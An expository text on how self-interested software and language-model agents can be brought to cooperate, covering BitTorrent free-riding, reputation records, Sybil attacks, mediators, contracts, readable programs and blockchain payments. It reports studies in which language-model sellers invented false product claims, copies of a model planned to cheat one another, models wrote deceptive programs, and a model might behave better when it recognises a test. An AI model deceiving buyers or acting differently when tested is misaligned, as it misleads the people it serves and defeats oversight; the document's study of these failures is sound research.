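Tit-for-tat also allows an agent to give no more than it must. A BitTorrent program had to send data fast enough to rank among a partner's best sources, but sending faster earned it nothing extra from that partner. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues estimated in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007) that a program sending 100 kilobytes a second to each partner could cut its rate to 15 and reduce its chance of getting data back by only 1%. A further cut to 10 would reduce the chance by roughly 40%.

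Piatek and colleagues built a program called BitTyrant to find that threshold for each partner. It estimates how much it must send each partner and how much it will receive, then serves the partners with the best ratio first until it runs out of capacity. It sends 10% less to a partner that has reciprocated for three rounds, and offers 20% more to one that stops reciprocating. They ran BitTyrant beside an ordinary program in 114 real groups of downloaders, with the same upload limit for both. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of downloads were at least twice as fast.

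They then tested what would happen if everyone used BitTyrant, on a network of 350 research machines. Downloads became faster on average as long as users still gave away their spare capacity, because BitTyrant used fast connections sooner. When fast machines withheld capacity that did not speed up their own downloads, the average download time for a slow machine rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Even for a machine that could upload 100 kilobytes a second, it rose from 108 to 190 seconds. Each user still did better with BitTyrant than with an ordinary program, which made the choice of program a social dilemma.

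Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well mainly because a small minority of fast users uploaded more than tit-for-tat required, and because most people ran the software without trying to cheat. Agents that look for savings on their owners' behalf would weaken that protection, because owners would no longer need the skill or inclination to write a client like BitTyrant themselves.

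### Records for agents that seldom meet twice

Two BitTorrent programs may exchange hundreds of pieces with each other, but a buyer's agent may never meet the same seller's agent again. If agents can see one another's past conduct, an agent that breaks a promise can still lose the trust of future partners. The condition for cooperation is the same as before, except that the continuation probability is now the chance of another round with anyone who can see the record.

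*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives an example from the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers comment on each other after a sale. After a mix-up, one seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. But users also hesitated to criticise others for fear of criticism in return, and eBay's founder had to urge them to report bad experiences. The reliability of a reputation record therefore depends on the incentives of the people who write it.

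The simplest record, called first-order, shows what an agent did but not to whom, which can discourage agents from punishing cheats. Suppose agent A has a history of broken promises and meets agent B, which has a clean record. B expects A to cheat again, so it would get 0 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it. But if B breaks its promise, later partners see only that it broke one. If they all treat B as a cheat, it gets 1 instead of 2 in each later round, an expected loss of 4 at a continuation probability of 0.8. B therefore does better by keeping its promise, and A goes unpunished.

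A higher-order record solves this by also showing what B's partner had done before. Later agents can see that B was punishing a cheat and continue to trust B. They can also identify an agent that never punishes anyone and leaves others to deter cheats. But judging B now requires A's history, and judging A fairly requires the histories of A's partners, so the record grows quickly. Tewolde and colleagues note that simple first-order rules seem to explain human behaviour better, and language models in their tests cooperated slightly less when they had the longer record.

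An open environment may have no central record, so an agent has to collect evidence from several sources and decide how far to trust each. Franks found that gossip about reputations can make up for some of the missing information and reduce the disadvantage of being poorly connected.

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes FIRE, a reputation model for open environments. Suppose a collector's agent is considering a workshop and scores each kind of evidence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The scores and weights here are invented.

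1. Direct experience. The agent looks up its own past dealings with the workshop. One earlier repair was satisfactory but late, so it scores this at 0.5.
2. Roles. It considers what the relationship between the two parties implies. Both belong to the same cycling association, whose members usually treat one another decently, which is worth 0.2.
3. Witnesses. It asks other agents about the workshop. Several complain of delays, giving an average of −0.4.
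4. References. It asks the workshop for signed testimonials from past customers, which score 0.9. The workshop chose them, so they probably show it at its best, but they are available even when the agent can find no witnesses.
5. Combination. The agent combines the four into one assessment. With weights of 4, 1, 2 and 1, the result is (2 + 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 8, or about 0.29. An agent with no experience of the workshop would have only the last three sources, and would arrive at 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 0.08.

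The model also rates the credibility of witnesses, so that an agent can discount those whose reports have proved inaccurate. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004) gave an earlier account of the model in *FIRE* and reported benchmarks in which it helped agents choose suitable partners. Because the model uses four sources, it is still useful when any one of them is missing, but two of the four consist of other agents' opinions, which a determined cheat can try to fabricate.

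### A penalty for language-model sellers

The operator of a platform with a central record has to decide how heavily to penalize a seller for a complaint, and it may be unable to check who is right. A buyer who says that a jacket is not waterproof may have received a bad jacket or may have misread the label. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., July 2026) tested a penalty that relies on complaints alone.

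The experimenters built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, with a language model writing each seller's product listings. A seller saw some of a product's true features and could add others. The experimenters knew all the true features, so they could measure the share of added claims that were false. Under competitive pressure, sellers instructed to be honest still invented 63–80% of their additions, depending on the model. The pressure was heavy-handed, with one prompt telling sellers that their only objective was to beat competitors and another telling them to "Ignore generic disclaimers". The figures therefore show how models resolve contradictory orders more than how they behave in an ordinary shop.

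When four language models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with a single invented feature, each chose the false listing at least 80% of the time. A seller that told the truth would therefore lose customers unless lying had some other disadvantage.

In the penalty rule, each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which recovers gradually and which the platform displays as up to five stars. The operator deducts

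*c* × (1 + *λr*) × (complaint rate − *τ*)

whenever the complaint rate is above *τ*, and nothing otherwise. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance *τ*, about 7.5%, forgives the mistaken complaints that even an honest seller receives. The factor *λ*, about 3.6, makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise them less and so complain about fewer of their lies. If 17.5% of buyers complain, a seller with five stars loses 0.46*c*, and one with two and a half stars loses 0.28*c*.

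As intended, the tolerance protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this rule but 89% without the tolerance. They kept 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three established reputation rules. The rule also gave the best overall result with all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

Getting the sellers to stop lying was harder. The penalty alone barely changed what they wrote, even though it reduced their stars and sales. They changed only when the experimenters added a note after a seller's reputation fell, telling the seller that its latest change was hurting it and should be reversed. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 for the other two. Sellers that didn't keep the note in memory went back to lying once their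 reputations recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because sellers that faced no penalty went on lying. A bland note given at the same moments had no effect. But they did not give the real note to sellers that faced no penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of being told to undo a change. It shows that a penalty designed for a rational seller may not deter a language model that does not connect its losses with its lies. The derivation at the start of this section assumes that the agent makes this connection.

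A seller that understood the rule perfectly could lie just enough to stay within the tolerance. The experimenters calculated that such a seller would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. Models instructed to try this could not judge the limit and lost their reputations. However, the complaints came from a formula, and the sellers ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sellers also did not collude, and each brand kept one identity throughout, whereas a real seller with a one-star rating might open another shop.

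### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

One popular BitTorrent program made trial uploads less often to partners that had taken more than they gave. Piatek and colleagues pointed out that a cheat could erase this record by disconnecting and returning under a new client identifier. Programs could prevent this by remembering network addresses, but only for users who could not easily change their addresses.

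Friedman and Resnick worked out how much everyone else loses when new names are free. In their model, agents meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoff differences as the promises about the latch and the van. In each round, some agents leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see every name's full history. If names are permanent, agents can cooperate with everyone except those that misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly all of them will behave. If names are free, an agent can cheat to gain 1, then take a new name and be treated like a real newcomer.

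The remedy is to treat newcomers worse. Newcomers keep their promises, but established agents sometimes break theirs to newcomers and so take part of the newcomers' gain. Suppose a tenth of the agents leave in each round, and established agents exploit newcomers with probability *q*. A newcomer has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established agent, and loses 2 if that agent exploits it. It has a 0.1 chance of meeting another newcomer, and then misses the extra 1 that an established agent could have gained through exploitation. Being new therefore reduces an agent's expected payoff by (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × *q*, or 1.9*q*. A cheat suffers this loss only if it is still around in the next round, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 1.9*q* = 1.71*q*. To offset the gain of 1 from cheating, *q* must be at least about 0.58.

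Exploiting a newcomer is part of the arrangement, so it must not count against an established agent. Here too, the record has to show whom an agent defected against.

These dues waste part of the gain from cooperation, because the newcomer loses 2 when the established agent gains 1. If a tenth of agents leave in each round, the average agent gets about 95% of what full cooperation would add. Trusting newcomers whenever nobody cheated in the previous round would rarely help in a large population, because somebody nearly always makes a mistake. Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes are possible and the population is large, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one with these dues.

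The dues imposed on newcomers can be milder than outright cheating. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. People who traded game cards by post expected the party without a reputation to send first. The owner of a new agent should likewise expect worse terms for a while, even if the agent is honest.

### One party with many names

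An agent that cheats can escape a bad reputation by changing its name, or fake a good one by using several names at once. Suppose ten real customers rate a workshop at −1, and its owner creates forty agents that rate it at 1. The workshop's average rating rises from −1 to 0.6. The owner could also use these agents against a rival. If the rival has 100 sales and five mistaken complaints, its 5% complaint rate is within the 7.5% tolerance that Yang and colleagues used. Ten more purchases by the owner's agents, each followed by a complaint, would raise the rate to nearly 14%.

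Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the tactic in which one party presents many identities, and argued that an open system can hardly prevent it without a trusted authority. An agent sees only the identities presented to it, not the parties behind them. It can test those identities directly or accept ones that others vouch for, but neither method prevents the attack.

A direct test of whether identities belong to different parties has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computing puzzles within a short time. A party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. The tester also has to test all the identities at once, because otherwise an attacker can pass one test and then reuse the same computer to pass the next under another name, without limit.

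Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. If an agent accepts anyone whom five accepted identities recommend, an attacker with five accepted identities can introduce any number of others. Even an attacker with modest resources can build up recommendations by approaching different groups of honest agents at different times. To prevent this, all participants would need similar resources and would have to test everyone simultaneously. Douceur considered neither condition realistic in a large system.

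Attackers with a larger budget have an advantage among language-model agents too. An owner can give each copy of an agent its own name, writing style and history of small purchases, so differences in how agents write are poor evidence that they have different owners. A reputation model such as FIRE can discount a witness whose reports prove wrong, but by then the owner may have created another witness.

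### Deposits, verified owners and signed credentials

A platform or a group of agents can make names costly, find out who is behind each name, or obtain proof that each party has only one. These methods differ in cost and in how much they reveal about the parties.

| Method | Main cost | Loss of privacy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit for each name | Money tied up, which may exclude poorer owners | Small, though payments may be traceable | A rich owner can buy many names, and someone must decide when to take a deposit |
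| Verified owner | Checking documents or meeting owners in person | Large, because the checker can link an owner to all its agents' dealings | Owners may use stolen or borrowed identities |
| Signed credential, one per owner | The same checks, plus an issuer that everyone trusts | Moderate, because the issuer knows who applied but need not know which name they use | Owners may lose, sell or lend a credential |

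A deposit has to exceed everything an agent can gain by cheating before it is caught. If an agent gains 1 from each partner it cheats and can cheat ten before the first complaint appears, a deposit of 2 is far too small. Friedman and Resnick point out that charging for names also burdens some people more than others. In their example, a fee weighs a hundred times as heavily on the poor as on the rich, so a fee that deters a rich cheat keeps out poor but honest participants. They saw one advantage in an entry fee over a forfeitable deposit, which is that nobody has to judge whether an agent has misbehaved.

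Verifying owners deals with cheats who return under new names and those who use several at once, if the checks are thorough. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but adds that someone has to ensure each party gets only one identity, usually by hand or in person, and has to cancel lost or stolen identities. This is slow for millions of agents. The certifier also gets a record of who bought what from whom, unless it separates the check from the name that an agent uses.

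Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to give each person only one approved pseudonym without the issuer learning whose it is. The applicant puts a letter with a chosen pseudonym into an envelope, together with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. The applicant can then use the letter to show that the issuer approved the pseudonym, although the issuer has never seen it. A cryptographic method called a blind signature does the same with electronic keys. An applicant should wait before using the new name, because an issuer that saw it appear straight after an application could guess whose it was.

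Each person would get one such name for each community, such as a marketplace or a group of support forums. A cheat could not escape its record there, and nobody could connect the name with the same person's dealings elsewhere. Agents could refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacked a name, so they would not need to exploit honest newcomers. The names could be voluntary, since an owner who declined one would be signalling that it might want to start afresh.

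Proposals for language-model agents so far combine parts of these methods. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that uses a blockchain to store each agent's cryptographic identity, stated abilities, deposit, reputation, rewards and penalties. A coordinating program assigns tasks partly by reputation, and another agent checks the results. In tests with agents that misbehaved constantly or from time to time, the system contained 99.3% of their output.

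A register of this kind gives an agent a lasting name and something to lose. But like other schemes based on cryptographic keys, it doesn't show who the owner is, how many other keys they hold, or whether they authorised a particular deal. An owner who can afford several deposits could register several agents and have them praise one another, although a central check on the agents' work would limit the effect of this praise. Such checks are easier for code or arithmetic than for a bicycle repair. Iris scans would address the problem of multiple keys but considerably reduce privacy. Some platforms also have their own sign-in rules.

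An owner can earn a five-star rating with one model and set of instructions, then replace both overnight while keeping the same key, a problem that hardly arises with human traders. One hidden sentence of instructions can decide whether a seller cheats, as in Erlei and Meub's market. The old agent's record is therefore a poor guide to the new agent's conduct. It is a better guide to the owner, who chose both agents and stands to lose the good reputation, so a reputation should follow the owner through every change of software.

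## Mediators, contracts and programs that read each other

A good reputation is worth protecting only if there will be more deals. An owner who is about to move abroad, or who can freely return under a new name, loses little when their agent breaks a promise. Two agents with such owners can still cooperate if they make binding commitments before acting. They can hand the decision to a mediator, sign a contract that penalizes cheating, or show each other the programs that will choose their actions.

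The promises about the latch and the van show how each method works. As before, each agent gets 2 if both keep their promises and 1 if both break them. If only one breaks its promise, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This time the agents meet only once.

### A mediator that acts for both agents

A mediator is a trusted third party that uses a rule published in advance to act for agents that delegate to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz set out the theory in 2009. Their mediator has no power over an agent that acts for itself. Suppose the bicycle agents can use a mediator with this rule. If both delegate, the mediator keeps both promises by ordering the latch and paying for the van. If only one delegates, the mediator breaks that agent's promise.

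| Seller's agent (rows), buyer's agent (columns) | Delegate | Keep the promise | Break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Keep the promise | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Break the promise | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents delegate, each gets 2. An agent that leaves the mediator gets at most 1, because the mediator then breaks the promise on the other agent's behalf. Delegating never yields less than breaking the promise, and it yields more if the partner also delegates, so an agent can delegate without trusting its partner. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection, with both agents breaking their promises, remains an equilibrium under a mediator, because neither gains by being the only one to delegate.

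The rule for a lone delegator matters most, because if the mediator kept that agent's promise, the partner could break its own and take 3. A rule can also be too harsh. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents propose mediators, vote on them and decide trade by trade whether to delegate. The agents' instructions warn that cancelling the trade when only one side delegates prevents exploitation "but may discourage use".

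The bicycle sale shows why. The sale itself is worth 1 to each owner, so cancelling it leaves both with 0. Suppose the partner delegates with probability *p* and otherwise breaks its promise. Delegating then yields 2*p* on average, and breaking the promise yields 1 − *p*. Delegating is better only when *p* is above one-third, so the agents again face a stag hunt.

Punishing an agent for not delegating to the mediator can also hurt the agents that did. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives an example in which agents reserve tables at restaurants with limited seating. To punish an agent that books for itself, the mediator sends all its clients to the same restaurant, which leaves them worse off too. The bicycle agents avoid this problem because breaking a promise is the best reply to a partner that might break its own.

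According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator needs to ask each agent only whether it will delegate. They also proved that in symmetric games, where all agents face the same choices and payoffs, some mediator can always make the best total outcome an equilibrium. It is harder to stop several agents from leaving together for their joint benefit, because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents can form more than a thousand groups.

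### A contract that pays the cheated side

A contract lets agents act for themselves but changes what their actions cost. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example for the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent that defects pays 1.5 to a partner that cooperates. They use the bicycle agents' game with every payoff lowered by 3, which does not affect the incentives. For the latch and the van, the contract produces these payoffs:

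| Seller's agent (rows), buyer's agent (columns) | Keep the promise | Break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Break the promise | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Keeping the promise now yields 2 instead of 1.5 if the partner keeps its own, and 1.5 instead of 1 if it doesn't, so it is the best choice whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, since an agent would otherwise gain 1 by breaking its promise. The payment compensates the cheated agent, unlike a fine that goes to the platform operator, so neither agent needs any assurance about its partner.

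Both agents have reason to sign, because each expects 2 with the contract and 1 without it. If they then keep their promises, no money changes hands.

The contract regulates payments and leaves the agents free to choose their actions. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) explains that contracts which dictate actions can be harder to specify and enforce, because the agents may have to agree in advance what to do in every situation. Payments can also persuade an agent to do work that benefits only others. In Cleanup, a simulated game that Christoffersen and colleagues used, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. A selfish agent would not agree to clean the river for nothing, but it may do so if it is paid for each piece of rubbish.

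Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in this game and four others. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total in groups of two, four and eight, while agents that could only give each other gifts did not. In larger groups playing Cleanup, ordinary training worked less well, probably because agents had to learn how to act under each contract while still learning which contracts to propose. Results improved when the agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts and then learned to negotiate.

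A contract that produces the best total may still divide it unequally. Suppose only the seller's agent can propose a contract, and the buyer's agent can only accept or refuse. The seller's agent can add a signing fee of 0.9, which leaves the buyer with 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it would get by refusing, and gives the seller 2.9. In the general proof by Christoffersen and colleagues, the proposer takes the entire gain. Letting several agents propose contracts might not help, because an agent might use its proposal to improve its position before the next one, and the total could fall. Limits on payments can make the division fairer, but they may also rule out some useful contracts.

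### Why both sides should have to accept

An agent could also bind itself to pay another without the other's consent. Such a one-sided promise can prevent cooperation, even though the other agent can only receive money from it. Jackson and Wilkie showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; final version 2005) that this can happen even when promises are fully enforceable and everybody knows the payoffs.

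In their example, two agents can each contribute to something that both use, at a cost of 5 to the contributor. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma with larger temptations to defect than the one about the latch and the van.

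Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then a best reply to a partner that contributes. But agent A can do better with a different promise, to pay agent B 1.1 for every contribution, including A's own. If B still promises A 2 for contributing, the payoffs become:

| Agent A (rows), agent B (columns) | Contribute | Do not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
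| Do not contribute | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A has made contributing so expensive for itself that it will not contribute, whatever B does. B foresees this and contributes alone, because a payoff of 0.1 is better than nothing. A now gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3. B could have used the same trick against A, so the original pair of helpful promises is not an equilibrium.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe a case where promises worsen an outcome that was already good. Two agents are heading towards each other, and their total payoff is highest, at 3, if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first agent promises to pay the second 20 if exactly that happens. This makes swerving too expensive for the first agent, so the second swerves instead and the total falls to 2. The first agent gains 1 and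 never has to make the payment.

One-sided promises can succeed, but only with the right payoffs, and the owners of two agents seldom know the exact payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie proved that for such promises to sustain cooperation between two agents, each must get at least as much from cooperating as it could get if it alone were able to make promises. In the contribution game, an agent in that position could get almost 3, more than the 2 it gets from cooperating. With the latch and the van, it could break its own promise and pay its partner just over 1 to keep the partner's, for a payoff of just under 2. Cooperation yields 2, so one-sided promises can succeed there.

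Cooperation depends less on such details when both sides must accept the promises. Geffner and colleagues consider a vote held after the agents announce their promises, in which a single objection cancels all of them. If A promises 1.1 per contribution, B can object, and both then contribute nothing and get 0. A therefore does better by making the promise B expects.

Geffner and colleagues consider such a veto unrealistic in many settings, because it lets agents cancel promises that were supposed to be binding. They propose that agents make small promises in several rounds and continue only while everyone agrees. Suppose a joint project is worth 10 to one agent and costs the other 3, and both lose 2 if only one starts it. The first agent can promise the second a total of 6 in six steps, which leaves the first with 4 and the second with 3. If the first agent departs from the plan, the second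 ends the process and neither starts the project. No single promise is large enough to remove this threat. The agents still have to bargain over how to divide the gain of 7.

Jackson and Wilkie warn that after both agents sign a contract, one of them could make a one-sided offer that undoes part of it, so the contract should exclude such offers.

### Programs that read each other

Software agents can commit themselves in a way that people cannot, by letting others read the code that determines their choices. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines owners who submit programs to a shared computer, where each program can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and refuses to cooperate otherwise.

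If both owners submit this program, the two files match and each owner gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the files differ, the remaining copy breaks its promise, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by unilaterally switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

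Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this type can support any outcome that gives each owner at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. For the latch and the van, that minimum is 1. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. For example, the seller's program might always keep its promise while the buyer's program keeps its promise only half the time, which gives the seller an average of 1 and the buyer 2.5. The owners therefore still have to choose which cooperative outcome they want.

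The exact-copy program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Two firms that wrote the program independently would almost certainly produce different files. A sturdier program has to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written.

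*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) achieves this with mathematical proofs. Its programs keep a promise if they can prove from the other program's code that the other will keep its own. They cannot be exploited, because no valid proof exists that a cheat will cooperate. When two such programs meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the circularity:

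1. Take the statement "both programs keep their promises". If a proof of this statement existed, each program would find it and keep its promise, so the statement would be true.
2. The programs can prove what step 1 says, namely that the statement is true if it is provable.
3. By Löb's theorem, whenever that much is provable, the statement itself is provable too. Both programs therefore find a proof and keep their promises.

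The 2016 paper extends this approach to programs with limited computing power.

A program can also run the other program to see what it would do. If both do this, neither finishes, because each simulates the other simulating it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a program that never finishes as a defector. Under that rule, both would lose the gain from cooperation.

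A little randomness solves the problem. With a small probability, say 0.1, the program keeps its promise without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so the chain is about ten simulations long on average. The last program in the chain keeps its promise and each earlier one copies that choice, so both programs keep their promises. Against this program, one that always breaks its promise would get 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so its owner would do better to cooperate.

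*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this program is easy to write, but that simulation becomes harder with three agents. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts an average of 1.8 new ones, so the expected number of simulations grows without limit.

### When the agent is a language model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do in a particular deal. Nobody can therefore prove how it will behave for now, but a computer can easily check whether two agents have identical weights. Identical weights are not enough for cooperation, because the owners' instructions also matter. In Erlei and Meub's market, copies of GPT-5.1 planned to cheat one another.

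Simulation is still possible, since a program can run a model without understanding it. The seller's agent could run a copy of the buyer's agent and see whether it paid for the van. An accurate simulation would need the buyer's instructions, which might include the highest price the buyer would pay. A trusted operator could run the simulation privately, but a model that recognised the test might behave better in it than in the real sale.

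The most practical method is for the language model to write a short conventional program that makes the final decision. Other agents can read and test this program even though they cannot read the model that wrote it. The language model can handle the haggling, and the program can then decide whether to pay for the van.

Research applying machine learning to program equilibrium is recent. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified only one published study. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) have since tested language models in games where players submit programs that their opponents can read. The models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs. Models that can write readable code therefore will not necessarily use it to cooperate, and an agent that receives such a program has to check it for tricks.

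### Who enforces the commitment

Each method needs someone to make the commitment binding. The platform operator can usually do this in a closed environment, but agents in an open one have to find an outside enforcer.

| Commitment | Closed environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The operator acts for both agents | A third party that both owners trust, or a blockchain program |
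| Contract with payments | The operator moves money between accounts, and a court can settle disputes | A court if the owners are known, or an escrow service or blockchain program that holds deposits |
| Readable programs | The operator runs the programs and carries out their decisions | A blockchain runs the published code, for decisions about assets it records |

A mediator needs the most trust, because it has to spend the owners' money. An operator that already handles payments is well placed to act as the mediator, but it may favour its own agents if it also sells on the platform. Readable programs need someone to guarantee that the displayed code is the code that runs, and someone to carry out the result. Tennenholtz's shared computer works out each program's choice but may not have the authority to execute it. If the seller's program's choice is to order the latch, the seller could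 still cancel the order.

A court can enforce a contract against owners it can identify if it can establish what their agents did, though few owners would go to court over something as small as a latch. Jackson and Wilkie note that a promise to pay which depends only on the promiser's own conduct may be unenforceable, because the other side has given nothing in return. A contract in which both agents accept obligations is safer.

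An escrow service avoids the need to collect money afterwards. Each agent deposits 1.5 in advance, and the service returns both deposits if the agents keep their promises. Jackson and Wilkie found that a third party of this kind can make cooperation an equilibrium even where one-sided promises between two agents fail. Without the third party, an agent can undo its partner's commitment. If A pledges a large sum to B in case A cheats, B can cancel the effect by promising to refund it. If A also pledges the same sum to an outsider, B would have to refund twice as much as it received to cancel the effect.

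Escrow still depends on accurate evidence. Suppose an inspector's report on each agent is wrong with probability *e*, and any agent reported for cheating pays the other 1.5. Breaking a promise raises an agent's chance of having to pay from *e* to 1 − *e*, which adds 1.5 × (1 − 2*e*) to its expected payment. This increase exceeds the gain of 1 from cheating only if *e* is below one-sixth. If the inspector were wrong a quarter of the time, the payment would have to be above 2 to deter cheating.

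A blockchain program, or smart contract, can replace the escrow service or the mediator, but the bicycle agents would still need an inspector. Smart contracts are better suited to sales of digital assets, because the blockchain itself records whether each side has delivered.

### What agents use on blockchains

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents use public blockchains. By 3 August 2026, a shared identity register for agents had 386,665 entries across 26 blockchains, along with 527,270 feedback records. One blockchain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback, while another had 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the feedback. A large register is therefore weak evidence that agents use one another's reputations.

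Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments in 30 days on one blockchain through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services such as access to data. The payments totalled about $639,000, or 5.5 cents each on average. Card networks could hardly handle such small payments, because a typical fixed fee is 30 cents. The payments involved 16,892 buyer addresses and 84,314 seller addresses, but one party can have several addresses.

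These figures show that agents can pay one another, but not how often they use binding contracts. An ordinary x402 payment transfers money without holding it until the buyer has checked the work. Jin and colleagues also examined 605 wallets linked to agents' services. Most of the transactions they could identify were transfers, permissions to spend and currency exchanges. They could not classify just over half of the transactions, and some of those may have involved escrow. A transaction from one of these wallets also does not prove that an agent initiated it.

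Jin and colleagues used language models to classify problems that developers had reported in public software projects. Of 377 relevant reports, 118 concerned missing security controls, such as a tool that let an agent run any command on its host computer. Weak security also undermines commitments, because anyone who steals an agent's signing key can make payments in its name. One project responded by moving its keys to a separate service that checks each request before signing.

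Only nine reports concerned the payment process itself, but they show how an automatic exchange can fail. One system marked a job as complete and stored the results even when the payment had failed. Another carried out paid work after checking that the buyer had authorised payment, but never collected the money. In a third, the seller's server rejected a valid payment. Only one of the nine received a substantive response from the project concerned, compared with just over half of all reports.

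The project that had stored unpaid work changed its software to collect payment before starting a job, and Jin and colleagues recommend that other services also wait for payment before they deliver. This protects the seller, but a dishonest seller could take the money and deliver nothing. A buyer can accept that risk on a 5.5-cent purchase and stop using a seller that cheats, but it would have more reason to insist on escrow for a $65 bicycle.

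## Platform operators: who may enter and under what rules

A platform operator can get agents to cooperate by setting rules for all of them before they arrive and refusing entry to those likely to break the rules. This saves agents from having to work out a contract for each sale. It also gives the operator, which often has its own commercial interests, power over every agent owner who wants to trade on the platform. In 2026 a dispute over who may shut out a customer's agent reached a US appeals court, and several groups of firms published common standards for letting agents in.

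### A traffic rule for robots

In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a theory of social laws, which are restrictions that a designer places on agents in advance so that they don't get in one another's way. Their main example is a group of robots that move around a grid one square at a time and must not collide. The robots could negotiate over every square, or a central computer could plan every route, but either would take a great deal of communication. One of Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws avoids it by making every robot move constantly along a one-way loop through all the squares. On a four-by-four grid, the loop could look like this:

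| → | → | → | ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ↑ | ↓ | ← | ← |
| ↑ | → | → | ↓ |
| ↑ | ← | ← | ← |

Robots that start on different squares always stay the same distance apart along the loop, so they never collide, without needing any information about one another. But travel is slow. A robot on the second square of the second row takes nine moves to reach the square on its left. On a 100-by-100 grid, a trip to a neighbouring square could take 9,999 moves. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed a more elaborate law that makes trips much shorter, provided there are not too many robots.

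Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can still reach its goals, whatever the other agents do within the law. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions, but it would not be useful because agents that need to move could not reach their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is computationally hard in general, though easier under certain conditions.

They also assumed that the robots would obey, but a robot whose owner is in a hurry has a reason not to. If it wants the square on its left and no other robot is about to enter that square, it can cut across and save eight moves. The law makes cheating easier, because a cheat can predict exactly where the obedient robots will be. But two robots that cut into the same empty square will collide. A designer who builds all the robots can leave such moves out of their programs, but an operator that admits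 other people's agents has to block them in some other way.

### Institutions that check every message

Electronic institutions set entry conditions and rules for agents that interact by sending messages. Researchers in Barcelona began developing them in the 1990s, using as their model the fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes, where the price of each lot falls until a buyer accepts it.

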